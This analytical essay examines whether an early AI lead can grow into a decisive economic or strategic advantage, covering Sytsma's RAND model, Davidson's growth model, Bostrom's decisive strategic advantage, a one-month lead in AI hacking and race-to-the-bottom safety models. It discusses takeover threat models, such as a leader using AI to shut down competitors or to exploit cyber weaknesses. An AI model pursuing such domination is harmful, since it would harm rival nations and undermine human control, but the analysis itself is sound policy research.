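Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. A true doubling would meet Cunningham and colleagues' threshold if the newer model were no more than about 4.5 points better. But self-reports are poor evidence of a true doubling. The median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount to keep their coding agents for three months. If 60 people with agents can do the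 work of 100 without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The companies and the questions differ, but 1.7 is much closer than 12 to the change in pace that METR measured.

Before the report came out, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly a doubling of pace because of AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already met it, and calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. That calculation extends about a year of data from one company, so it is a better reason to take the possibility seriously than to trust the date.

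Even if a developer's pace of progress really doubles, its lead also depends on its rivals' pace. Suppose a rival was level with Anthropic in October 2025 and kept to the old pace while Anthropic made two years of progress in one. The rival would now be a year behind at the old pace. If it then doubled its pace, it would reach Anthropic's present level in six months, although Anthropic would have moved on by then. If both had doubled their pace at the same time, there would be no gap.

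### What each side has to show

Anyone who expects leads to grow has to show that a developer's research speed depends mainly on models and methods that its rivals cannot buy, copy or rediscover. METR's finding about unreleased models is initial evidence of this, but it covers only one company. They must also show that the feedback stays above the threshold for long enough to matter. Testing that would require developers to publish how much they spend on people, experiments and AI agents, and how fast their algorithms improve. Controlled trials in which some research teams get a better model than others would be more convincing than surveys.

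Those who expect convergence need evidence that algorithms still spread quickly now that developers publish less, and that small differences in loss or test scores remain unimportant in long tasks and direct competition. Falling prices for good models are not enough evidence, because customers can benefit from the leader's progress while rival developers fall further behind.

The delay between the best models and the best open-weight models, recently about four months, is a partial test of whether a lead is growing or shrinking. If the whole field doubles its pace and the delay shrinks to two months, followers are sharing in whatever caused the speed-up. If the delay stays at four months, it represents twice as much progress as before. The test would need to include unreleased models, since a developer can widen its lead for months before the public sees it.

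## A model of when an early AI lead becomes permanent

A country that is ahead in AI research can also use AI more widely, earn more from it and spend the extra income on chips and data centres. Each of these may widen its lead. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, models when these effects together would make an early lead permanent. Sytsma defines decisive economic advantage as a regime in which economic feedback makes the leader's advantage grow until the follower cannot catch up. The term refers to an advantage in income, unlike Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, which concerns world domination.

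### Four gaps between two economies

Sytsma models two economies, a leader and a follower, whose AI systems can do any work a person can. Each economy's output depends on its capital, the quality of its technology and its effective labour, which counts each AI agent as η human workers.

He expresses each of the leader's advantages as the natural logarithm of a ratio. If the leader's technology is r times as good as the follower's, the technology gap x is ln(r). A lead of 10 per cent gives an x of about 0.1, a twofold lead 0.69 and a hundredfold lead 4.6. In the same way, z is the gap in deployment (effective labour per person), h the gap in AI hardware, k the gap in other capital and y the gap in income per person:

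y = αk + (1 − α)(x + z)

Here α is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. Suppose the leader has technology twice as good and twice as much effective labour per person. With equal capital, it earns 4^0.7 times as much as the follower, or about 2.6 times. If its higher productivity then attracts four times as much capital as the follower has, it earns four times as much as the follower.

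Four more equations describe how fast the gaps change:

dx/dt = φ + λx × x + β × (the smaller of z and h)

dz/dt = ξ + ρ × x + λz × z − τ × (z − h, if positive)

dh/dt = ψ + μ × y + λh × h

dk/dt = δ × (y − k)

| Coefficient | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | Temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 a year each |
| λx | How fast the technology gap grows by itself, or shrinks if negative | −0.30 to 0.50 |
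| λz | How fast the deployment gap shrinks as the follower adopts AI too | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast the hardware gap shrinks as the follower builds its own | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider use improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens use | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a shortage of hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much higher income adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
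| δ | Share of capital that wears out each year | 0.07 to 0.12 |
| η | Work done by one AI agent, in human workers | 1 to 16 |

If λ is −0.14, a gap with nothing to sustain it halves about every five years. The upper limit for η is based on an agent that works all 168 hours of the week instead of 40 and is about four times as efficient as a person.

In this model, hardware becomes scarce when the leader's deployment gap exceeds its hardware gap. Planned deployment beyond that point adds nothing to income or learning. This rule is crude because it can limit a leader that still has plenty of unused chips.

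The capital equation describes an economy with slow investment. If only capital lags, half of the remaining shortfall disappears in 8 to 14 years. Sytsma also runs a version in which capital adjusts immediately, so k equals y and, with ample hardware, y equals x + z.

### When a gap feeds itself

Suppose that the head start is over, so φ, ξ and ψ are zero, that hardware is ample, and that λx and λz are both negative. Better technology widens use, and the deployment gap settles where this gain balances its natural decay:

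z = ρx / (−λz)

Putting this into the technology equation gives

dx/dt = (λx + βρ / (−λz)) × x

The bracket is positive, and the gap grows, when

βρ > λx × λz

The loop in which use improves the technology and better technology increases use has to be stronger than the product of the two decay rates. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel.

If hardware is scarce, the leader can learn only from the AI it has the chips to run, so h replaces z. With fast capital, income is then x + h, and the hardware equation becomes

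dh/dt = μx + (λh + μ) × h

The same steps lead to the condition

βμ > λx × (λh + μ)

In this model, income pays for hardware, hardware allows more use, and use improves the technology, which raises income again. A chip shortage slows the leader but can also protect its lead, because the poorer follower cannot buy chips as fast. If capital builds up slowly, the shortage lasts longer, but the loop stays the same. When hardware is ample, slow capital growth only delays the widening of the income gap.

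Both conditions are needed only if λx is negative. When λx is positive, the technology gap widens by itself and no other term in its equation shrinks it, so the leader always pulls away.

Neither condition depends on the size of the head start. Once either condition holds, any lead grows, however small, and its initial size affects only the timing. Because x is a logarithm, the ratio between leader and follower squares each time the gap in x doubles. After five doublings, a 10 per cent lead has become a 21-fold one. A leader that starts 21 per cent ahead instead of 10 per cent reaches any larger lead one doubling time sooner.

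### The example economies, checked by hand

Sytsma illustrates the model with four sets of coefficients. To check them, suppose that the gaps grow in step at a yearly rate g. With ample hardware, the equations reduce to

(g − λx)(g − λz) = βρ

With scarce hardware, λh + μ replaces λz and μ replaces ρ. The larger solution for g gives the long-run doubling or halving time.

| Example | λx, λz, λh | β, ρ, μ | Gap with ample hardware | Gap with scarce hardware |
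|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.25 each | 0.05, 0.1, 0.01 | halves in 3.9 years | halves in 3.1 years |
| Stable gap | −0.15 each | 0.2, 0.4, 0.05 | doubles in 5.2 years | halves in 32 years |
| Development flywheel | −0.2 each | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | doubles in 1.0 year | doubles in 4.5 years |
| Intelligence explosion | 0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.15 | doubles in 4.9 years | hardware stays ample |

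For the flywheel with ample hardware, g is −0.2 + 0.9 = 0.7, so the gap doubles about once a year. That pace cannot last, because the hardware gap would grow to only 22 per cent of the deployment gap. Hardware soon becomes scarce, and the gap then doubles every 4.5 years, about as fast as in the intelligence explosion. That last example also has a μ of 0.15, which is outside the range in Sytsma's simulations.

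The "stable gap" economy would diverge if it had enough chips, because βρ (0.08) exceeds λx × λz (0.0225). It converges because chips are scarce. Under scarcity, βμ is 0.010, below the threshold of 0.015, and the gap closes by only about a third in 20 years. If β and μ were each 20 per cent higher, the gap would grow instead, but it would take almost two centuries to double. An economy can be on the diverging side of the threshold for decades without anyone noticing.

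### Four thousand simulated races

Nobody knows the real coefficients, so Sytsma drew them at random from the ranges above, with every value equally likely, and simulated 20 years of competition. He repeated this 4,000 times, with head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. Each row of the table averages the versions with fast and slow capital.

| Head start | Gap converges | Diverges, but income gap stays below 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
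|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 22% | 36% | 42% |
| 6 months | 21% | 30% | 49% |
| 12 months | 20% | 29% | 51% |
| 24 months | 21% | 19% | 60% |

About a fifth of the runs converge regardless of how long the head start is, as the conditions imply. A longer head start widens the final gap but doesn't make divergence more likely.

A hundredfold income gap after 20 years requires the leader to grow about 26 per cent a year faster than the follower. If the leader then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, that would be ten times the follower's entire annual output.

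Of the 2,024 runs that reached this gap, 1,942 (96 per cent) had a positive λx, meaning that better AI directly sped up further progress. Of the rest, the loop through income and hardware produced 80 and the development flywheel produced two. Sytsma's blog post, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to the hundredfold gap of about 10 years with self-reinforcing progress and 14.5 years without it.

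In the runs that diverged without reaching the hundredfold gap, the leader's income after 20 years was on average 30 per cent higher than the follower's. Sytsma counts these runs as cases of decisive economic advantage because the gap is still growing. But a follower that close can still compete, so the hundredfold figure is the better measure of decisive outcomes.

### What a follower can do

Sytsma also reran the hundredfold cases with the follower intervening once the leader's income was five times the follower's. In what he calls full-stack denial, the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and makes it harder for the leader to turn income into new hardware. In ecosystem containment, the follower limits the leader's sales in other countries.

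| Strong version of the policy | Prevents the hundredfold gap when λx is positive | Prevents it when λx is negative |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | 1% | 19% |

Where denial failed against self-reinforcing progress, it delayed the hundredfold gap by only 1.3 years on average.

The 12 per cent depends heavily on how strong Sytsma assumed the policy to be. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, but 88 per cent of the positive values he could draw are above 0.06, so the technology gap still widens by itself in most of these runs. He did not test a policy of spreading the leader's methods to its rivals, which might lower λx much more.

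He concludes that acting early may matter more than acting forcefully. When progress is self-reinforcing, strong denial that starts early prevents the hundredfold gap about a quarter of the time. But in the equations, a gap of any size eventually closes if a policy brings the coefficients back below the threshold. Early action helps in the simulations mainly because the gap then has less time to reach a hundredfold before the 20 years end.

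A follower also needs to control something that the leader cannot easily replace. The United States currently leads in AI and is also the country restricting exports of advanced chips, so this policy would be much harder for China to use.

### Why 80 per cent is not a probability

About 80 per cent of the runs diverge, but this is weak evidence of how likely divergence is, because most of the result comes from the range chosen for λx. Sytsma drew λx uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs (62.5 per cent) had a positive value, which guarantees divergence. Among the other 1,500 or so, 44 per cent diverged and 5 per cent reached the hundredfold gap.

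From these shares one can estimate what the simulations would have shown with a different proportion of positive draws:

| Draws with positive λx | Runs that diverge | Runs that reach a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 5% |
| 10% | 49% | 13% |
| 25% | 58% | 24% |
| 62.5%, as in the simulations | 79% | 51% |

Someone who thinks self-reinforcing progress unlikely should thus expect far fewer extreme outcomes than the headline figures suggest.

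The upper limit of 0.50 also appears to rest on a mistake. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency every six months, a growth rate of 1.4 a year, and that automating research would make this four times as fast. He assumes that half of the extra progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of it remains out of the follower's reach:

0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 = 0.53

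This is the speed at which the gap x widens while only the leader has automated its research. In the model, however, λx is multiplied by x, so it should measure how much faster the gap widens for each unit of existing gap. The two are equal only when x is 1, which means the leader's technology is already 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Over ten years, a 10 per cent lead becomes about 160-fold if x grows by a constant 0.5 a year, but about 1.4 million-fold if λx is 0.5.

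Estimates of how strongly AI speeds up its own development give a better idea of the sign of λx. Cunningham and colleagues measure the feedback by an elasticity E, the percentage increase in the pace of improvement when algorithms become 1 per cent better, including the help of better AI. For two developers with equal resources and no exchange of ideas,

λx ≈ (E − 1) × g

where g is now the yearly growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. Their rough calibration puts E below 1, though rising, so λx would probably be negative even without any copying by the follower.

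The lower limit of −0.30 may also be too cautious. Sytsma based it on how quickly ordinary research becomes obsolete. But according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure. That is a decay rate of about −1.5 a year, five times as fast as the limit. At that rate, even the flywheel economy would converge once its hardware became scarce, because βμ would be 0.09, below the threshold of 0.15. This is weak evidence for the exact rate, because a single strong Chinese model can suddenly close a gap in test scores, and test scores are a poor measure of technology across an economy. But it is a good reason to include faster decay in the simulations.

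The ranges for β and ρ also favour divergence. Sytsma acknowledges that neither coefficient has an empirical precedent and lets each range from 0 to 1, so their product averages 0.25. When λx is negative, λx × λz is at most 0.108, so most of these runs also diverge if hardware is ample. A β of 0.9 would mean that a leader with twice the deployment improves its technology by 87 per cent relative to the follower in a single year from experience alone, which is far more than OpenAI gained from ChatGPT's early popularity.

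### Human bottlenecks, constant coefficients and trade

If AI can substitute perfectly for human workers, an economy can grow by adding AI agents without ever running short of people. Suppose the leader's AI does the work of 100 people for every human worker and the follower's does the work of 10. With perfect substitution, the leader has 101/11, or 9.2, times as much effective labour as the follower. If the elasticity of substitution between human and AI labour is 2, the ratio is 7.0. If the elasticity is 0.5, because AI cannot do certain essential tasks, ten times as much AI gives the leader only 9 per cent more effective labour.

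Sytsma considers imperfect substitution in an appendix and argues that it matters less as AI takes over more of the work. That is true only if the elasticity of substitution is above 1. Below 1, human labour becomes a tighter bottleneck as AI becomes more abundant, so a leader can have far better AI but hardly any more income.

The assumption that the coefficients stay constant is hard to defend over 20 years. If λx stayed at 0.5, a 10 per cent technology lead would grow into a ratio between leader and follower with more than 900 digits. A shortage of chips, data or human researchers would weaken the feedback long before that. If λx were 0.5 for three years and −0.2 afterwards, the same lead would grow to 53 per cent and then shrink. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster when they were further behind, some of the diverging gaps would level off at a large but finite size.

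The model also leaves out trade between the two economies. In reality, a follower could rent the leader's AI, which would narrow the deployment gap but give the leader more income to spend on hardware. Renting might also give the follower less reason to develop its own AI. Trade could therefore favour either side, and the simulations do not show which.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Trade is central to another growth model, which Tom Davidson presents in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He assumes that advanced AI lets countries turn output into more labour, so that growth speeds up as an economy gets larger. A country with output Y₀ at the start then has, after t years,

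Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where k is a constant. Its growth rate is kY, so the larger of two economies always grows faster. Suppose that their outputs are 60 and 40 and that they start out growing by 3 and 2 per cent a year. The larger is 1.5 times the size of the smaller at the start, 2.25 times after 20 years, 6 times after 30 and 51 times after 33.

This is similar to Sytsma's model with a positive λx that keeps rising. The choice of equation leads to divergence, and the formula has no term like Sytsma's decay rates. Davidson instead discusses in words what might prevent divergence.

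Countries that trade grow as one economy, so the size of the whole trading bloc matters. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the other three-quarters could outgrow it by trading among themselves. A country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States and its allies already have that much, and Davidson thinks a lead in AI could bring the United States above half by itself. Cutting off trade would be expensive, since no country makes everything it needs, but he thinks a leader might accept a temporary loss for lasting dominance.

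He thinks the strongest objection is that followers can copy technology the leader had to invent. American AI companies would also compete to sell their services to foreign factories, so much of the new machinery would be built abroad. He concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

A reply in the online discussion *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* disputes this, arguing that leaks will become rare once AI systems do all the research, because no human employees will know the secrets and no human spies can join the team. Even a small country could then outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked it or imposed a strict embargo. In Sytsma's terms, λx would rise just as AI took over research. The argument is plausible for research methods but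 weaker for robots and chips, which a buyer can take apart.

Davidson also asks whether a single company could do it. After gaining a monopoly on the best AI, it would have to build more physical capital than the rest of the world owns, about $400 trillion, before a rival caught up. Starting with $1 trillion and doubling every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. If its capital doubled once a year, which is closer to what he expects soon after AI matches human abilities, it would have only $1.7 trillion by then. He considers the scenario unlikely, but more plausible if a burst of software progress comes first.

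Followers could still catch up once the leader's technology approached its limits. Davidson suggests that a country could prevent this by claiming resources in space while it was ahead. If a country with 90 per cent of world output took 90 per cent of the solar system's energy, its share would no longer depend on better technology.

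## From a capability lead to power over rivals

A rich country can dictate to its rivals only if it turns its wealth into force, or into control over something they need. A developer or state with the best AI must do the same with its lead. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one sufficient for world domination. Because whoever has such an advantage need not use it, he asks separately whether the winner would form a singleton, his term for a single global decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major coordination problems.

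Whether an advantage is decisive depends on the opponents. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating rivals may also be harder than destroying them, because a state that can destroy its rivals may still be vulnerable to retaliation.

KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading guide to Bostrom's book, prompted a discussion of historical cases. Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro each overthrew an empire of millions after arriving with a few hundred Spaniards. Local rebels and diseases to which the Spanish were immune helped them, and the Aztecs and Incas had no time to copy Spanish ships and steel. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years after 1945 and did not try to conquer the Soviet Union. One reader thought it could have done so by attacking Soviet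 cities early and quickly replacing its few bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany.

### One winner or many competitors

Bostrom thinks a single project could get far enough ahead if its progress were fast. In past races between large technical projects, the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next one. That may be enough if a system goes from human level to far beyond it in days or weeks, since the leader could complete that rise before its closest rival has properly started. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, also expects one winner. He argues that if better AI builds still better AI, and ability rises sharply at the end, a seven-day lead could be enough for the leader to restrict or shut down its competitors.

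The economist Robin Hanson objects on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that such a project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. He thinks intelligence means being good at many mental tasks that depend on separate skills, so there is no one place to improve it. He compares the lone project to a blacksmith in the year 1000 who hopes to forge an entire industry by himself. If better software makes it easier to write more software, people outside the project benefit too. Like Paul Christiano, he also thinks secrecy would cost the project money.

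Christiano estimated in a guest section of Katja Grace's guide that a team with a $1 billion budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Its work would then be worth about $10 trillion, roughly an eighth of world output when he wrote. Budgets have grown since, and a developer that spends $50 billion a year would need only a 200-fold gain to reach the same figure. Christiano thought such a jump unlikely, but he agreed with Bostrom that a very fast one could be decisive, especially if it surprised the world.

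The record since 2014 supports parts of both views. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, that new models tend to improve at mathematics, coding and writing at the same time. If this continues, the first group to reach one important threshold will be the first to reach many, which counts against Hanson's claim that intelligence has no single place to improve. But rivals have usually matched each improvement within months, as Hanson and Christiano would have expected. The main disagreement left is whether progress could become so fast that a lead of a few months is enough to gain power over rivals.

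### A test for converting a lead

To gain power over its rivals, a leader must have a capability that they lack, put it to use on a large enough scale, and achieve an effect that they cannot block. It must do all this before they catch up. In the simplest case, this requires

time lead > time to deploy + time to take effect

Suppose a state's AI designs a much better drone, and its rivals will have an equally good design in four months. If a factory needs a year to produce the drones in useful numbers, the design lead runs out eight months before the drones are ready. If the AI instead produces software that can run on existing computers within two weeks, the state has about three and a half months to use it before its rivals catch up.

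This version of the test is strict, because the follower also needs time to deploy. The leader has the capability in use alone for

time lead + follower's deployment time − leader's deployment time

If the leader has a drone design four months before the follower but takes 12 months to deploy the drones, and the follower takes two, the follower will have its drones six months before the leader.

Kyle Dotterrer, a US Army research scientist, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that fielding speed will decide who has the advantage in military AI. The physics of nuclear fission is in textbooks, yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons, largely because the materials are scarce and governments can restrict them. By contrast, AI researchers publish many of their ideas, and the necessary chips are commercial products. Dotterrer estimates that open-weight models are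 about three months behind the best ones. The US Department of Defense now wants its forces to integrate new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. If they did, they would have each new level of ability about two months before an opponent who waited for an open-weight model and deployed it at once.

Faster research can make the test harder to pass. If the whole field speeds up tenfold, a four-month lead shrinks to 12 days, but the drone factory still takes a year unless AI speeds up production as well. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary interviewed by Pruet and colleagues, similarly thinks that AI's effect on armed forces depends mainly on how well they absorb it.

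A lead in test scores also may not give the leader a capability that rivals lack. Pruet and colleagues give the example of traps in military planning, which a planner can detect only by looking far enough ahead. If detecting a trap requires planning ten moves ahead, a system that plans ten moves ahead can trap one that plans nine, but a system that plans eleven has no advantage over one that plans ten.

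### A month's lead in hacking

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a 32-step simulated cyberattack that the UK government's AI Security Institute uses to test models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reportedly finished it in May, so Anthropic's lead by this measure was about a month. That figure is rough because the dates depend on when each developer made its model available for testing. Success in a simulation is also weak evidence of how a model would do against defenders who notice an attack and respond.

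A month is enough to deploy software on existing computers. Anthropic, or defenders with access to its model, could have used the time to look for weaknesses in widely used programs and warn their makers. A hostile state with the same lead could have stolen information or disrupted some organisations. Some of these effects would have outlasted the lead, since the state would still have the stolen information after a rival caught up.

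A month would not have been enough to disarm a nuclear power, occupy territory, or keep control of another country's computer networks while their owners disconnected and rebuilt them. The lead was also in one narrow field. Pruet and colleagues use "spiky" for AI with extraordinary ability in a few areas, such as cybersecurity. A lead of this kind falls far short of a decisive strategic advantage, though its holder could still do serious harm.

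The same inequality applies to defence. If companies need three months to fix their software and install the updates everywhere, a one-month lead in finding weaknesses protects only the organisations that can act quickly.

### Many agents or better ones

A developer with the best model may face a rival that has more computers and can run more copies of a weaker model. To compare them, suppose a group's strength is the quality of its agents multiplied by their number raised to a power p. Having ten times as many agents then makes up for a 10^p-fold gap in quality.

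| Task | p | Quality gap that ten times as many agents offset |
|---|---|---|
| Combat under Lanchester's square law | 2 | 100 to 1 |
| Combat under the linear law | 1 | 10 to 1 |
| Research, if extra workers add much less each time | 0.5 | 3.2 to 1 |

The value of 0.5 for research is only an illustration. Parallel researchers repeat one another's work, compete for the same computers and wait for results before choosing the next experiment. Pruet and colleagues ask whether a country with ten times its adversary's computing power would make discoveries decisively faster. At p = 0.5, it would work only about three times as fast, which is still a large advantage. In combat, the evidence for the square law is weak, so numbers may matter less than in the first row.

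Success in hacking can come from a better model or from more attempts. Suppose a model must get 32 steps right in a row. If it succeeds at each step 95 per cent of the time, it finishes 19 per cent of its attempts. A model that succeeds at each step 97 per cent of the time finishes 38 per cent, so a lead of two percentage points per step doubles the success rate. But if the weaker model can make ten independent attempts, it finishes at least once 88 per cent of the time.

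Many copies of a weaker model can make up for its lower quality when failed attempts have little consequence and go unnoticed. If the first failed attempt alerts the defenders, the better model has a clear advantage. Extra copies also don't help if the task includes a step the weaker model can't do.

### What can block a leader

Nuclear weapons are probably the hardest obstacle to complete domination, because a leader would have to prevent retaliation as well as win a fight. Several nuclear powers keep missiles on submarines that are very difficult to find. Suppose an opponent has four such submarines at sea, and AI gives the leader a 90 per cent chance of locating and destroying each one. The chance of destroying all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, so about one time in three at least one submarine survives to fire back. Even at 99 per cent per submarine, the chance of failure is about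 4 per cent, without counting missiles on land.

AI could weaken this protection over time. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times as fast, so that by 2040 the field has made a century of progress. By then, the last of the US Navy's 12 planned Columbia-class missile submarines might not have gone on its first patrol. But the same research could also help submarines hide, and a leader would still have to build sensors and install them across the oceans.

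Private developers also operate under governments that can tax, regulate or seize them. Christiano thought a government was much more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to start taking over the world's resources. Bostrom expected states to want to monitor or control AI projects if they saw an intelligence explosion coming. If a state seized a leading company, it would gain the company's lead while already having an army. This would make domination by a company less likely but could make domination by a country more likely.

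The leader may also depend on suppliers abroad. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* suggests that if rapid progress required better chips as well as better software, countries in the chip supply chain, such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, would share power. If it required a whole industrial base, China and the Gulf states would probably be heavily involved too. Rivals can also combine against the leader, and Kokotajlo says that people who doubt that one project could win expect them to.

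### When rivals believe that the winner takes all

A follower may act on the fear of a decisive advantage long before anyone has one. Pruet and colleagues compare gradual and abrupt improvement in AI. If improvement is gradual, a country that is behind has little reason to attack the leader's AI projects, because an attack would harm it more than staying behind. If improvement is abrupt, waiting could mean permanent defeat.

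Suppose a follower would lose 100 if the leader dominated it and 30 if it attacked the leader. If an attack would certainly prevent domination, the follower expects to lose less by attacking once it thinks the chance of domination is above 30 per cent. The decision depends on what the follower believes, even if that belief is wrong, so a leading developer that exaggerates its prospects to attract investors could make an attack more likely.

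Competitors who believe in a winner-take-all race may also neglect safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

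A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that both teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the follower accepts defeat, it can expect s(1 − e), where s is the leader's safety. To win, it must choose a safety level just below s − Δ, and that is also roughly what it can then expect to gain. It therefore has no reason to overtake if

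s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e)

This simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without being overtaken, so it chooses

s = Δ/e

or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 1, the leader's AI works only 10 per cent of the time. If the lead doubles, so does the chance of success.

Enmity depends partly on what the teams expect to happen to the loser. If they expect the runner-up to keep its income and security, e is small. At e = 0.2, the same lead of 0.1 gives a 50 per cent chance of success, and at e = 0.1 the leader takes every precaution. Teams that believe the winner takes all can therefore make a race dangerous even if they are wrong.

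Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know more about one another. The table shows the chance of disaster for two teams with an enmity of 1, calculated from the paper's formulas. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, so a larger μ means that skill matters more relative to cutting corners.

| μ | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
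|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Under full information, the danger comes from close races, because a leader that sees a rival just behind it cuts precautions. More teams make close races more common. With five teams instead of two, the chance of disaster at μ = 1 rises from 67 to 83 per cent. Public rankings of AI models could add to the danger by showing leaders how close their rivals are, although regulators and customers need them for other reasons.

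The model leaves out much of the real competition among developers. It has one prize and one moment of decision, and precautions always slow a developer down. In practice, a company that releases an unsafe product may lose customers or face a ban. The model also treats a large lead purely as a benefit, but a long lead gives a developer more time both for safety work and for turning its capability into power over others.

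### Lead size in company policy

Anthropic's safety policy now depends explicitly on what its competitors do. Earlier versions committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", which the July 2026 update kept. Under this version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) in the newsletter Transformer.

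Anthropic's main argument for the change is that the risk depends on all the leading developers together. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company thinks less responsible developers could take the lead if it slowed down alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

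The policy resembles the behaviour of the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which takes only the precautions its lead allows. A practical weakness is that the company must judge for itself whether its lead is significant. With rivals only weeks or months behind on public tests, it could often conclude that the lead is too small to justify a pause.

If every developer slowed down equally, their ranking would stay the same. In the model, if both teams raise their safety by 0.3, both scores fall by 0.3 and the same team wins with a safer AI. But an agreement to do this is fragile when the lead is small. If both teams agree to take every precaution, a safety level of 1, and the leader is ahead by 0.1, the follower can win by secretly cutting its safety to just under 0.9. At an enmity of 1, this raises its expected gain from 0 to almost 0.9.

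Developers therefore need a way to check on one another. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Evaluators slow a company down much less than a pause would, so a company can accept them unilaterally and lose little of its lead. Evaluators could also make a later agreement on pace easier to enforce if they were allowed to report what they saw to the other companies or to a regulator.
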